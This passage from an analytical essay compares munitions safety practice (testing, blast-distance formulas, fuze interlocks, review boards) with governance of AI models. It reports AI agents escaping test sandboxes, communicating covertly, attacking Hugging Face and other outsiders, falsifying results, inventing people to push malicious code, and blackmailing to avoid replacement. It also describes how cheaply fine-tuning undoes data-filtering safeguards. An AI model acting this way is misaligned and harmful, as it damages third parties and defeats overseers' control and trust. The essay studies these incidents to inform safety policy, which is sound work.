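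Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had backed away from its claim about secret access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. On 27 August, she ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that one of the two laws, on sabotage by an adversary, did not cover the company. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

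A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had deceptive and subversive acts in mind, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

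The majority had a good answer on control. Anthropic trains each new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Models lose value much faster than munitions, so the Pentagon would depend on Anthropic for new versions even though the company couldn't change the current one. But the Pentagon could still test a new version and keep the old one while it looked for another supplier, so this dependence is more a reason to avoid relying on Anthropic than a sign of imminent sabotage.

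The ruling lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but it doesn't bar the rest of the government from using it (Associated Press, 2026, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*). Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to reconsider (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

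Even the scope of the old terms is in dispute. Michael said on television in November that Anthropic would not allow weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), which is sympathetic to the Pentagon, lists weapons development among the uses the company had permitted.

The Pentagon had a strong case for not buying Claude on these terms. An officer who will answer for an operation should not have to ask a supplier's permission during it. The case for the label is weaker, because cancelling the contract would have solved that problem. The policy writer Dean Ball, also quoted by Noahpinion, roughly agrees. He thinks private firms probably shouldn't set policy limits for the military, and that the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why.

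### Responsibility that follows control

Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing project Drupal, thinks many parties can share responsibility without leaving a gap. In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), he argues that each party should be responsible for the choices it controls. Developers would be responsible for training, testing and release, and the sites that distribute models would be responsible for telling people where a model came from and whether its files are intact. Product companies would be responsible for what a system can access and when a person must approve its actions, and users for deliberate misuse.

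He once wanted something like an FDA for software, but now prefers the example of cars, because a drug has specific approved uses and a general-purpose model does not. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a drunk customer who later hurts someone.

This works fairly well for the hospital attack. It holds the product company responsible for failing to check who controlled the network, and the fine-tuner responsible for removing the refusals. It would also fill the gap in the Commission's guidelines, because it depends on what the fine-tuner changed rather than how much computing the change took. Its weakness is that several parties can each do a reasonable job and still leave a serious risk that nobody has looked at as a whole. A munitions programme avoids this by making one official accept the remaining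 risk of the whole system.

Published weights are a harder case. An attacker who downloads a model can do the work of the fine-tuner, the product company and the cloud host, so the only other party is the developer, which gave up control of the model at release. Holding the attacker responsible is fair, but it prevents little if the attacker is anonymous or in another country.

Buytaert concedes this loss of control, and would let a government block a model's release if there is clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that point, but he thought one eventually would. AISI expects that open-weight models may match Astra in 2027, which suggests that one could reach that point soon.

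The second condition may be harder to meet. If a Chinese company is about to publish a similar model, stopping an American one might achieve only a few months' delay. A government that applied Buytaert's test strictly could therefore find that a model was dangerous and still have no grounds to block it. Every developer could argue that others would release a similar model anyway, and a model would then be released without anyone having accepted the risk.

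The same kind of problem arises in munitions law with shells and bombs that fail to explode and stay in the ground after a war. Under a 2003 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whoever controls the land must clear them. If the side that fired them no longer controls the land, it must still help where feasible, with money, equipment or expertise. A similar rule could make the publisher of a dangerous model help pay to protect hospitals and water systems from it. The rule would work only if the publisher had money and was in a country whose courts would enforce it. Clearing a field removes the shells for good, but the owners of hospitals and water systems would have to keep defending them for as long as anyone had a copy of the model.

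## Testing and measuring the hazard

An official who accepts the risk of a munition can use tests on sample items, which give some idea of how easily it goes off by accident, and a formula for the distance at which an explosion should do only tolerable damage. Someone deciding whether to release an AI model may have thousands of test results, but no formula converts them into a safe distance. In 2026, some tests of models also led to attacks on people and companies outside the test.

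### Burning, dropping and shooting samples

The US standard *MIL-STD-2105D* describes tests for non-nuclear munitions. The tests are meant to give the reviewing officials enough information to make a decision. The testing company Element Defense (2025) lists the standard's six tests for accidental explosion unchanged under a newer revision, E.

Some of the tests imitate years of rough handling. In a typical sequence, testers X-ray a munition, shake it, keep it in changing temperatures and humidity for four days, and drop it 12 metres onto its nose, tail or side. Other samples spend 28 days in similar conditions before going through the same six tests as the M795 shells. In these tests, testers burn a munition in a fuel fire, heat another slowly until it reacts, and shoot others with bullets and fast metal fragments. They also hit one with the jet from an anti-tank warhead, and set one off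 beside others to see whether those explode too. In the fire, bullet and fragment tests, a munition passes if it does nothing worse than burn.

Testers can't try everything that might happen to a shell. An older version of the standard, EverySpec's *MIL-STD-2105 Rev. B*, calls for choosing the most probable and credible threats that would do the most damage.

Factories make munitions in lots, batches made from the same materials in the same way, and armies test samples from a lot before accepting the rest. If testers try n shells and none fails, they can be 95% confident that the share of bad shells is at most roughly 3/n, the approximate solution for p in (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. At that confidence level, sixty shells without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 5%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million shells, so the evidence for very rare accidents has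 to come from the design and from years of service records.

### The distance rule

The spacing between a store of explosives and its surroundings starts from a formula in the Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025):

D = K × W^(1/3)

The required distance in feet is K times the cube root of the weight of explosive in pounds, where K depends on what the distance has to protect. For inhabited buildings, K is 40 when the store holds less than 100,000 pounds. So 1,000 pounds of explosive needs 400 feet (40 × 10), and 8,000 pounds needs 800 feet (40 × 20). Eight times the explosive needs only twice the distance because a blast spreads in every direction, and the space it fills grows with the cube of the distance.

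| What the distance separates | K | Peak blast pressure (pounds per square inch) | Distance for 1,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two magazines, with a barricade | 6 | 27 | 60 feet |
| Two explosives workshops, with a barricade | 9 | 12 | 90 feet |
| Two explosives workshops, no barricade | 18 | 3.5 | 180 feet |
| Explosives and a public road | 24 to 30 | 2.3 to 1.7 | 240 feet |
| Explosives and an inhabited building | 40 to 50 | 1.2 to 0.9 | 400 feet |

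The higher values for roads and inhabited buildings apply to stores of more than 250,000 pounds.

The cube root comes from physics, but K is partly a policy choice. The Department of Defense says K depends on "the risk assumed or permitted". At K = 6, the blast would destroy ordinary buildings and kill people, so this spacing is only enough to stop one magazine from setting off the next. Even at K = 40, a one-by-two-foot window facing the explosion has an 85% chance of breaking. At K = 100, the chance would be 6%, but the 1,000-pound store would need 1,000 feet of clear ground instead of 400.

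Planners also have to decide how much explosive could go off at once. If proper barriers separate the stacks in a store, they count only the stack that needs the most distance. Otherwise they add up all the stacks. Ten 1,000-pound stacks need 400 feet with barriers and about 860 feet without.

The formula covers blast, but flying fragments may require more distance. It also works only for things that explode where they are, which matters for comparisons with AI. A rocket motor that catches fire in storage can fly away, and planners must disregard how far it might go because allowing for its full range would be impractical.

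### Training compute as a substitute for weight

The nearest counterpart to explosive weight is training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. Anyone with the records can add it up, and the total is available before the model has done anything. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends limits on compute for this reason, because they are objective and let a government act before a dangerous ability emerges. Several laws and rules use such limits:

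| Rule | Calculations in training | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The law presumes systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| California and New York laws | More than 10²⁶ | The developer must report serious incidents |
| US rules on investment in Chinese AI | More than 10²⁵ | US investors may not take part |
| US executive order of 2023, until President Trump revoked it in 2025 | More than 10²⁶ | The developer had to report to the government |
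| US export rule of January 2025, which the government did not enforce | More than 10²⁶ | Exporting unpublished weights would have needed a licence |

These rules identify models that deserve attention, but they do not set a distance or anything like one. Even for identifying those models, compute is a rough guide.

A thousand pounds of TNT is as powerful today as it was in 1950, but the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had halved this requirement about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below every limit in the table. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that a panel of experts regularly revise the limits. That would help, but lower limits would also catch more harmless models.

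Users can also make a model more capable by letting it do more computation when it answers, which researchers call inference compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing thresholds and finds that none counts inference compute. An ability that takes 10²⁶ training calculations when the model answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ when it can reason at length or make many attempts.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a better but still imperfect measure, which adds the logarithms of the two kinds of compute, each with its own weight:

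score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

If a and b were equal, dividing training compute by 100 and multiplying inference compute by 100 would leave the score unchanged. But users choose much of the inference compute after release, so a regulator couldn't calculate the score in advance, just as it couldn't determine a shell's final explosive weight if the buyer could add more later.

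Developers can also stay under a limit by distilling a larger model into a smaller one or fine-tuning a model that somebody else trained. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

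Most of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Independent investigators estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. That share depends partly on how many agents ran on each model, so the comparison is not clean. Still, a regulator who knew only the size of the two models would have had no reason to worry more about one than the other.

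*The Closing Window* (2026) sets two conditions for training thresholds to work. Advanced models must need large, monitored computing clusters, and models below the threshold must stay harmless. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examined whether lowering the threshold could fix a failure of the second condition without disrupting ordinary work. It compared the compute needed for several harmful campaigns using small models with the compute needed for work such as spam filtering, transcribing calls and predicting protein shapes. A threshold low enough to stop the campaigns would also disrupt much of the ordinary work.

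Supporters of compute limits often know that compute doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous a model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the compute used in the main stage of training a "highly imperfect proxy for risk" but still concentrates on it, because large training runs are easier to monitor than anything that comes later. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models to test, but it can't replace the tests. A munitions planner, by contrast, can work out the blast distance from the weight of explosive in a magazine without setting anything off.

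### One model, many situations

Models are easier to sample than shells in one respect. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so testers can't happen to pick a good copy from a bad batch. It also means that a fault in one copy is in all of them. If one shell in a hundred has a bad fuze, the rest may be fine, but a jailbreak that works on one copy of an open-weight model should work on every unmodified copy.

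Testers of models have to sample situations instead. Suppose they try 3,000 requests and get no harmful answers. By the same arithmetic as for shells, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one request in 1,000 produces a harmful answer. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still produce as many as 100,000 harmful answers a day. This limit holds only if the test requests are a fair sample of real ones. Attackers don't choose requests at random, so it may not hold for theirs.

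The same model can also behave very differently from one run to the next. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. Its *Incident Report* counts ten runs in which an agent went outside the test and acted against real people or organisations. Nine were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who checked only five Mythos 5 runs at random would have had a 29% chance of seeing none of the nine. These figures don't reliably show how often the behaviour would happen elsewhere, partly because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

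The amount of reasoning a model uses also makes a large difference to how it behaves. OpenAI says the agents behind the Hugging Face attack mostly used a very large amount of reasoning, and some pursued riskier strategies as they used more. A test of the same model with less reasoning might therefore have made it look safe. Shells also respond differently to different conditions, but a standard can specify the fire and the speed of the bullet used in a test. Nobody can list every combination of instructions, tools and reasoning effort that a model will be used with.

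Unlike a shell, a model can sometimes tell a test from real use. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Newer models may well do better.

A model can behave better when it recognises a test. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job and a chance to avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. Anthropic didn't assign these beliefs at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. But if even half of the gap is due to the model's belief that it was in a test, a model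 may pass a safety test only because it noticed the test.

Models can also interfere with the measurement, whereas munitions testers don't have to check whether a shell has altered the pressure gauge. Redwood Research worked on the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents took steps to hide cheating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. The examples the investigators saw were trial runs and were easy to notice.

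Even honest results need interpretation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from models that speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had seen extensive unpublished data and still could not settle whether they had. By contrast, two planners who use the same K and the same weight of explosive will get the same blast distance.

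### Tests that reached real systems

Three organisations reported in the summer of 2026 that models had attacked outsiders during hacking tests. All three had turned off the safeguards that normally limit hacking.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | About 1,200 agents, of which 700 joined the attack | Six of 141,006 runs in the first review | 10 of 122 runs |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face and other outside services | Three organisations, and later a fourth case | An open-source software project and several people |
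| Internet access | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| How staff found out | A security alert, six days after the main attack ended | A review of old transcripts | A general security alert |

At OpenAI, the trouble began in May, two months before the attack, when agents in training started leaving each other notes on a server meant only to provide software, and some reached the internet. One team noticed in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but OpenAI's August technical report says on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents overloaded the server on 4 July. Engineers repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

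The next day, agents found another way to leave notes and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

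OpenAI identifies four causes in the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a better score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting each other's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their notes. Many agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they wrongly thought the scoring system would also check how they had found it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

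Greenblatt and his colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment, so their account of the agents' behaviour is fairly trustworthy. But their agreement with OpenAI excluded from their review the quality of the company's safeguards and almost everything outside 7 to 13 July. The account of what staff knew in May and June comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environment. The models broke into three organisations. Anthropic could at first reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

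The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, and its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. This last result is encouraging, but the models faced different situations, so the three cases can't show that newer models are safer.

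In these cases, Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it mistook them for part of a test. The usual worry is the reverse, that a model will behave well because it recognises a test.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, which the first review also missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The wide search is reassuring, though one of the company's own models did most of the final checking.

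AISI, the UK institute, had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and shut down the test within about an hour.

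AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It attributes the rule-breaking to the agents' persistence, open internet access, the lack of live monitoring, and instructions that sometimes made the task look impossible within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

### Failures of the range and of the item

Before anyone fires on a munitions range, its staff work out where rounds and fragments could land and close that area. Anyone who sees something dangerous can call a ceasefire, and firing resumes only when the staff know what went wrong.

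Anthropic and Irregular thought the test environment was cut off from the internet when it was connected. Checking the connection before the test would have been like walking the fence of a firing range before firing. AISI left its environment open on purpose and relied on the agents to stay on target. It says this had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, but it was too slow to reconsider as models improved. OpenAI's clearest mistake was to keep testing after the 27 June alert, and then restart in July before the people in charge understood that the agents were communicating.

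OpenAI also in effect treated its agents as separate hazards when it should have planned for their combined hazard. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but the agents shared a server. An explosives planner would add together stacks of explosive that were not properly separated.

Better discipline would not have solved every problem. OpenAI had closed the boundary, but the agents got through it by finding previously unknown flaws. They shared what they found and recruited other agents. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 invented people, and when someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A shell can land in the wrong place, but it doesn't search for a way off the range, and the range staff can work out how far it could go.

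Anthropic calls its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software around the model. That is a fair description of how the models reached the internet, but it is less convincing for what Opus 4.7 did next, because the model had identified its target as a real company. The misconfiguration gave it the opportunity, but we would expect a person doing the same exercise to stop and ask.

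The nearest munitions equivalent to an agent that strays from its task is a guided missile that goes off course. Test ranges often fit missiles with a device that lets an officer destroy them in flight, because it may be impossible to close off everywhere a missile could reach. AISI is now introducing live monitoring that can similarly block an agent's actions during a test. This is harder to do well for an agent than for a missile. An officer can follow a missile's path on radar, but an agent that downloads a file may be doing its task or preparing to stray from it.

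Cutting off a model's internet access makes a test safer but can also make it less accurate. A shell burns in much the same way in an empty desert as in a crowded depot, so testers lose very little accuracy by moving it somewhere safe. AISI allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, and a model that does badly without it may be much more dangerous with it.

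## Which munitions safety practices survive

Selective transfer is the view that each munitions practice should be judged separately. On this view, people who deny that a model is a weapon can still learn from how weapons are stored. Heidy Khlaaf comes close to this position, because she would build on MIL-STD-882E but rejects several other methods that AI developers have borrowed from engineering.

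The test for every practice is whether a general-purpose model meets the assumption the practice depends on. If it doesn't, the next step is to look for a substitute that serves the same purpose. In the table, "before release" means that a practice can help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights but does little afterwards.

| Practice | What it assumes | AI counterpart in use | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
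|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the hazard out | Engineers can change the dangerous part and keep the function | Filtering training data | Partly | Partly, but cheap to undo |
| Adding safety devices | Users can't easily remove them | Safety classifiers | Yes | No |
| Interlocks | The conditions fail independently | Layers of safeguards | If the layers differ enough | No |
| Two-person authorisation | There is no other way to reach the item | Two-person approval for access to weights | Yes | Before release |
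| Independent review | Reviewers understand the item and can refuse it | Outside evaluators and audits | If reviewers can delay a release | Before release |
| Formal risk acceptance | Someone answers for a fixed design | Developers' release decisions | If repeated after changes | Before release |
| Accident reporting | The owner hears about accidents | State laws and company reports | Yes | Only if users or victims report |
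| Recall | The owner can reach every item | Withdrawing access | Yes | No |
| Disposal | Destroying the item ends the danger | Deleting weights | If the developer knows of every copy | No |
| Risk matrix | Analysts can estimate severity and probability | Draft scale for jailbreaks | For a defined use | For a defined use |
| Counting stock | A theft leaves a gap | Limits on outgoing data | Through the substitute | No |
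| Vetting users | The owner can refuse a user | Access tiers | For restricted versions | No |
| Safety distances | Danger grows with a measurable quantity | Limits on training compute | No | No |
| Test ranges | Staff can predict how far the item could go | Isolated test environments | If staff watch and can intervene | Before release |

The last four verdicts follow from how people copy, sell and test models. The others need more argument.

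### Removing the danger from the training data

The order of precedence in MIL-STD-882E ranks a safer design above an added device, and an added device above a warning or a procedure. The ranking makes sense for models too, and it matters most once somebody else has the weights:

| Rank | M795 shell | General-purpose model | Once somebody else has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Impossible, since it needs explosive | Don't build a model with the ability | Nothing to misuse |
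| Change the design | Less sensitive explosive | Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Works until the holder retrains the model |
| Add a device | Plug that melts in a fire | Safety classifier | The holder leaves it out |
| Warn people | Alarm in the store | Account monitoring | The developer sees nothing |
| Rely on procedures | Handling rules | Usage policy or licence | The holder can ignore it |

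Training a model to refuse requests is hard to classify as either a redesign or an added safety device. It changes the weights, as a redesign would, but people can remove it almost as easily as an added device.

Filtering training data is more promising because a model can't output information it never learned. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They drew up a list of key terms from about 24,000 biology documents and flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

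The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, whereas people can usually undo earlier safeguards in a few hundred steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50. The attacker would also need suitable text and some skill.

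Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, studied smaller specialised models that predict the properties of proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse on viruses and hardly affected them on anything else. But at predicting the effects of mutations, the largest filtered model was clearly worse for only one family of viruses, the one that includes HIV, and was almost as good as the unfiltered version for the influenza family. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing.

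Other researchers have tried to make the filter more precise or harder to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. These figures measure how poorly the model handled medicine immediately after filtered training, and an attacker may need far less computing to teach it the subject later.

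In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) added a second safeguard to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that pushed the model away from predicting medical documents correctly. An attacker then needed more medical text to undo the protection than with filtering alone. The difference grew with the size of the model, from about three times as much text for the smallest to 20 times as much for the largest, which had about a billion weights.

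| Study | What the researchers removed | Largest model, in weights | What it took to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text related to biological threats | 6.9 billion | Up to about 300 million tokens, or roughly $50 |
| Rathi and Radford | Medical words | 1.8 billion | Ten times as much as for a leading method applied after training |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents, with active suppression | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens, against 0.10 million for filtering alone |
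| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Glarou and Jaggi's factor of 20 is a real improvement, but it multiplies a very small number. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so training a model with a billion weights on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ calculations, which one modern AI chip can do in under a minute. On medical papers, the attack brought the model back only to the level of an equally small unfiltered model, and the model still answered medical questions worse than one that had only been filtered. If the factor keeps growing with model size, the method could become a serious obstacle, but nobody has tested it on a model large enough to be dangerous.

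Filtering therefore belongs in the second rank, because a protection that someone can undo for less than $100 hasn't eliminated the hazard. It could still stop people who lack suitable data or don't know how to fine-tune a model. The new explosive in the M795 is a stronger safeguard because a thief can't turn it into TNT.

Filtering the training data has more value in a hosted model, whose users can't freely change the weights. It would also make stolen weights less useful to a thief. But O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation, for instance through a search tool. Developers who filter therefore also have to think about what the model can look up.

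The redesigned shell was as deadly as the old one, so the Army gave up nothing it wanted. But a developer who removes virology knowledge from a model also takes it away from vaccine researchers. Maiwald and colleagues describe one possible answer, which is to train a model so that the dangerous knowledge collects in a small group of weights. The developer can then remove those weights from the public version and keep them in a version for trusted users.

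None of these four studies tried to remove the ability to break into networks. Removing it would probably be much harder, because finding flaws is part of ordinary programming, and a model trained without examples of software bugs would be of little use to people who fix them.

Some critics object to filtering on political grounds. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that the same methods let a government or company remove facts it dislikes. A list of keywords is enough to remove a historical event from training data, and a trained classifier can remove a viewpoint. Someone who tampers with public data can affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. A less sensitive explosive raises no similar worry. The risk of censorship is a good reason to let outsiders see what a developer has filtered, though publishing a full list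 of the removed pathogen research would partly defeat the purpose of removing it.

### Locks that fail separately

Fuzes from the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, and warheads sometimes went off accidentally. The modern rule is that a fuze must detect two independent physical conditions before it arms. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), slides by a US Army fuze engineer, traces this rule to the Second World War. In an artillery shell, the two conditions are typically the violent acceleration of firing and the spin from the barrel. Dropping the shell may jolt it, but won't make it spin thousands of times a minute.

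The US fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, sets limits on accidental arming: one in a million before launch, one in 10,000 before the shell leaves the barrel, and one in 1,000 before it is a safe distance away. Two locks that each fail once in 1,000 times can together meet the strictest limit, because

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Multiplying the locks' failure probabilities is valid only if the locks fail independently. Janow (2012), then chairman of the Army's fuze safety board, warns in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* of common cause failures, in which one cause, such as heat, disables two components at once. The revision he describes requires at least two independent safety features. It also requires tests in which engineers deliberately defeat a feature to see whether the others hold.

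Developers of hosted models also use several layers. Anthropic protects Fable 5 by training it to refuse, by running classifiers and by looking for patterns of misuse afterwards. It says that no layer is perfect but that together they make misuse very difficult. That is probably true, but the layers are less independent than the locks in a fuze, because the model and the classifiers process the same text. If the model and the classifiers each missed one dangerous request in 100 independently, both would miss one in 10,000. But if a tenth of the requests that fool the model also fool the classifiers, both would miss one in 1,000. An attacker can also search for requests that fool both.

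A stronger interlock would use a condition that a user can't create by typing. A security agent could require a login from an approved tester and a code that the target network's owner has placed on the network. A criminal who steals the tester's account would have the login but not the code. This interlock is very close to a fuze, and it would suit agents whose tasks have a clear target. It would be less useful for a chatbot that answers questions about chemistry, where there may be nothing outside the conversation to check.

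Fuze engineers also distrust software. According to Redington, the Army's fuze board advises analysts to assume a failure rate of around 100% for software and microprocessor logic. This lets them skip a complicated calculation, provided another lock keeps the total risk within the limit. A developer could likewise assume that a model's own refusals always fail, then check whether the remaining safeguards are good enough. For the technique that Amazon reported, the only remaining safeguard would be Fable 5's new classifier, with a failure rate that Anthropic puts below 1%. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, so comparing them to a detonating shell is rather harsh. The exercise still shows how much protection each layer provides.

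Interlocks fail for open-weight models because a single condition, possession of the weights, lets an attacker defeat all of them. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a further stage of training that scrambles how a model processes harmful subjects. Each method made up for some of the other's weaknesses, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the filtered-out information in the conversation.

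### Two people to reach the weights

Requiring two people to approve access works almost unchanged for AI models. In an early post on securing advanced models, Anthropic described a system in which no engineer has permanent access to the most sensitive computers. An engineer who needs access asks a co-worker for it, gives a business reason, and gets it for a limited time. When Anthropic strengthened its security in 2025, it listed two-person approval for access to model weights among more than 100 controls.

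The two-person rule works only if there is no other way in. A hacker who gets in through a flaw in the server doesn't need a co-worker's approval, so the rule has to be combined with other controls. The second person also has to think about the request. Peter Williams, who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, might have found it harder to copy them if he had needed to give a colleague a reason each time. But he was an executive, and a junior colleague might well have approved whatever he asked for.

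The two-person rule can protect an open-weight model's weights only until they are published. A developer could still require two senior people to approve the release, since nobody can reverse it.

### Reviewers who can refuse

The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a board that reviews fuzes, and the boards meet jointly when several services will use the same munition. Redington says the boards need "intimate knowledge of how the fuze works (no secret sauce)". If a design can't keep its safety features separate from the rest of the weapon, according to Janow's slides, the designers must explain why and prove to the review authority that the design is still safe.

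The boards are independent of the programme that needs the fuze, but not of the armed forces. Janow, for example, chaired the Army's board while running its fuze management office. To the extent that the arrangement works, it does so because reviewers see the whole design and can withhold acceptance.

Outside evaluators of AI models are often more independent and less powerful than munitions safety reviewers. Greenblatt and his colleagues were unpaid but could not review the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and METR could not approve or refuse Anthropic's models.

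In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. The idea suits what happened that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests, long before a release review would have examined them. An embedded evaluator might have asked in June why the tests were still running. But a company can withdraw its pledge, and access alone doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop anything.

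Illinois has an audit law for AI developers, which is a firmer basis for audits than a company's promise. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety plan could approve a company that followed a weak one, whereas a fuze board judges the design itself.

Government testing might eventually come closer to a fuze board. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised designated US agencies early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with company engineers to help test both. That could satisfy the requirement for intimate knowledge. But the commitment is voluntary and doesn't let the testers refuse a release. The government showed in June that it could stop a model, but it used an improvised export order after the release, when the decision affected every customer.

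### Accepted risks and missing evidence

Formal risk acceptance assumes a fixed design and one person who answers for it. A hosted model changes often, and several companies may share responsibility for a product built on it, but the developer can still formally accept the risk of its own part. The Department of Defense also requires the government to keep a record of the exact configuration, and the evidence behind the decision, for the life of the system. For a model, that would mean recording which versions of the weights, classifiers and instructions the developer tested. Anthropic replaced a classifier within three weeks of launching Fable 5, so a decision made on 9 June would not have covered the model that returned on 1 July.

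MIL-STD-882E also has a good rule for skipped work. If a programme skips any of the analyses or tests required for autonomous software that could kill someone, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then either pay for the work or prepare a formal assessment so that a senior official can accept a High risk.

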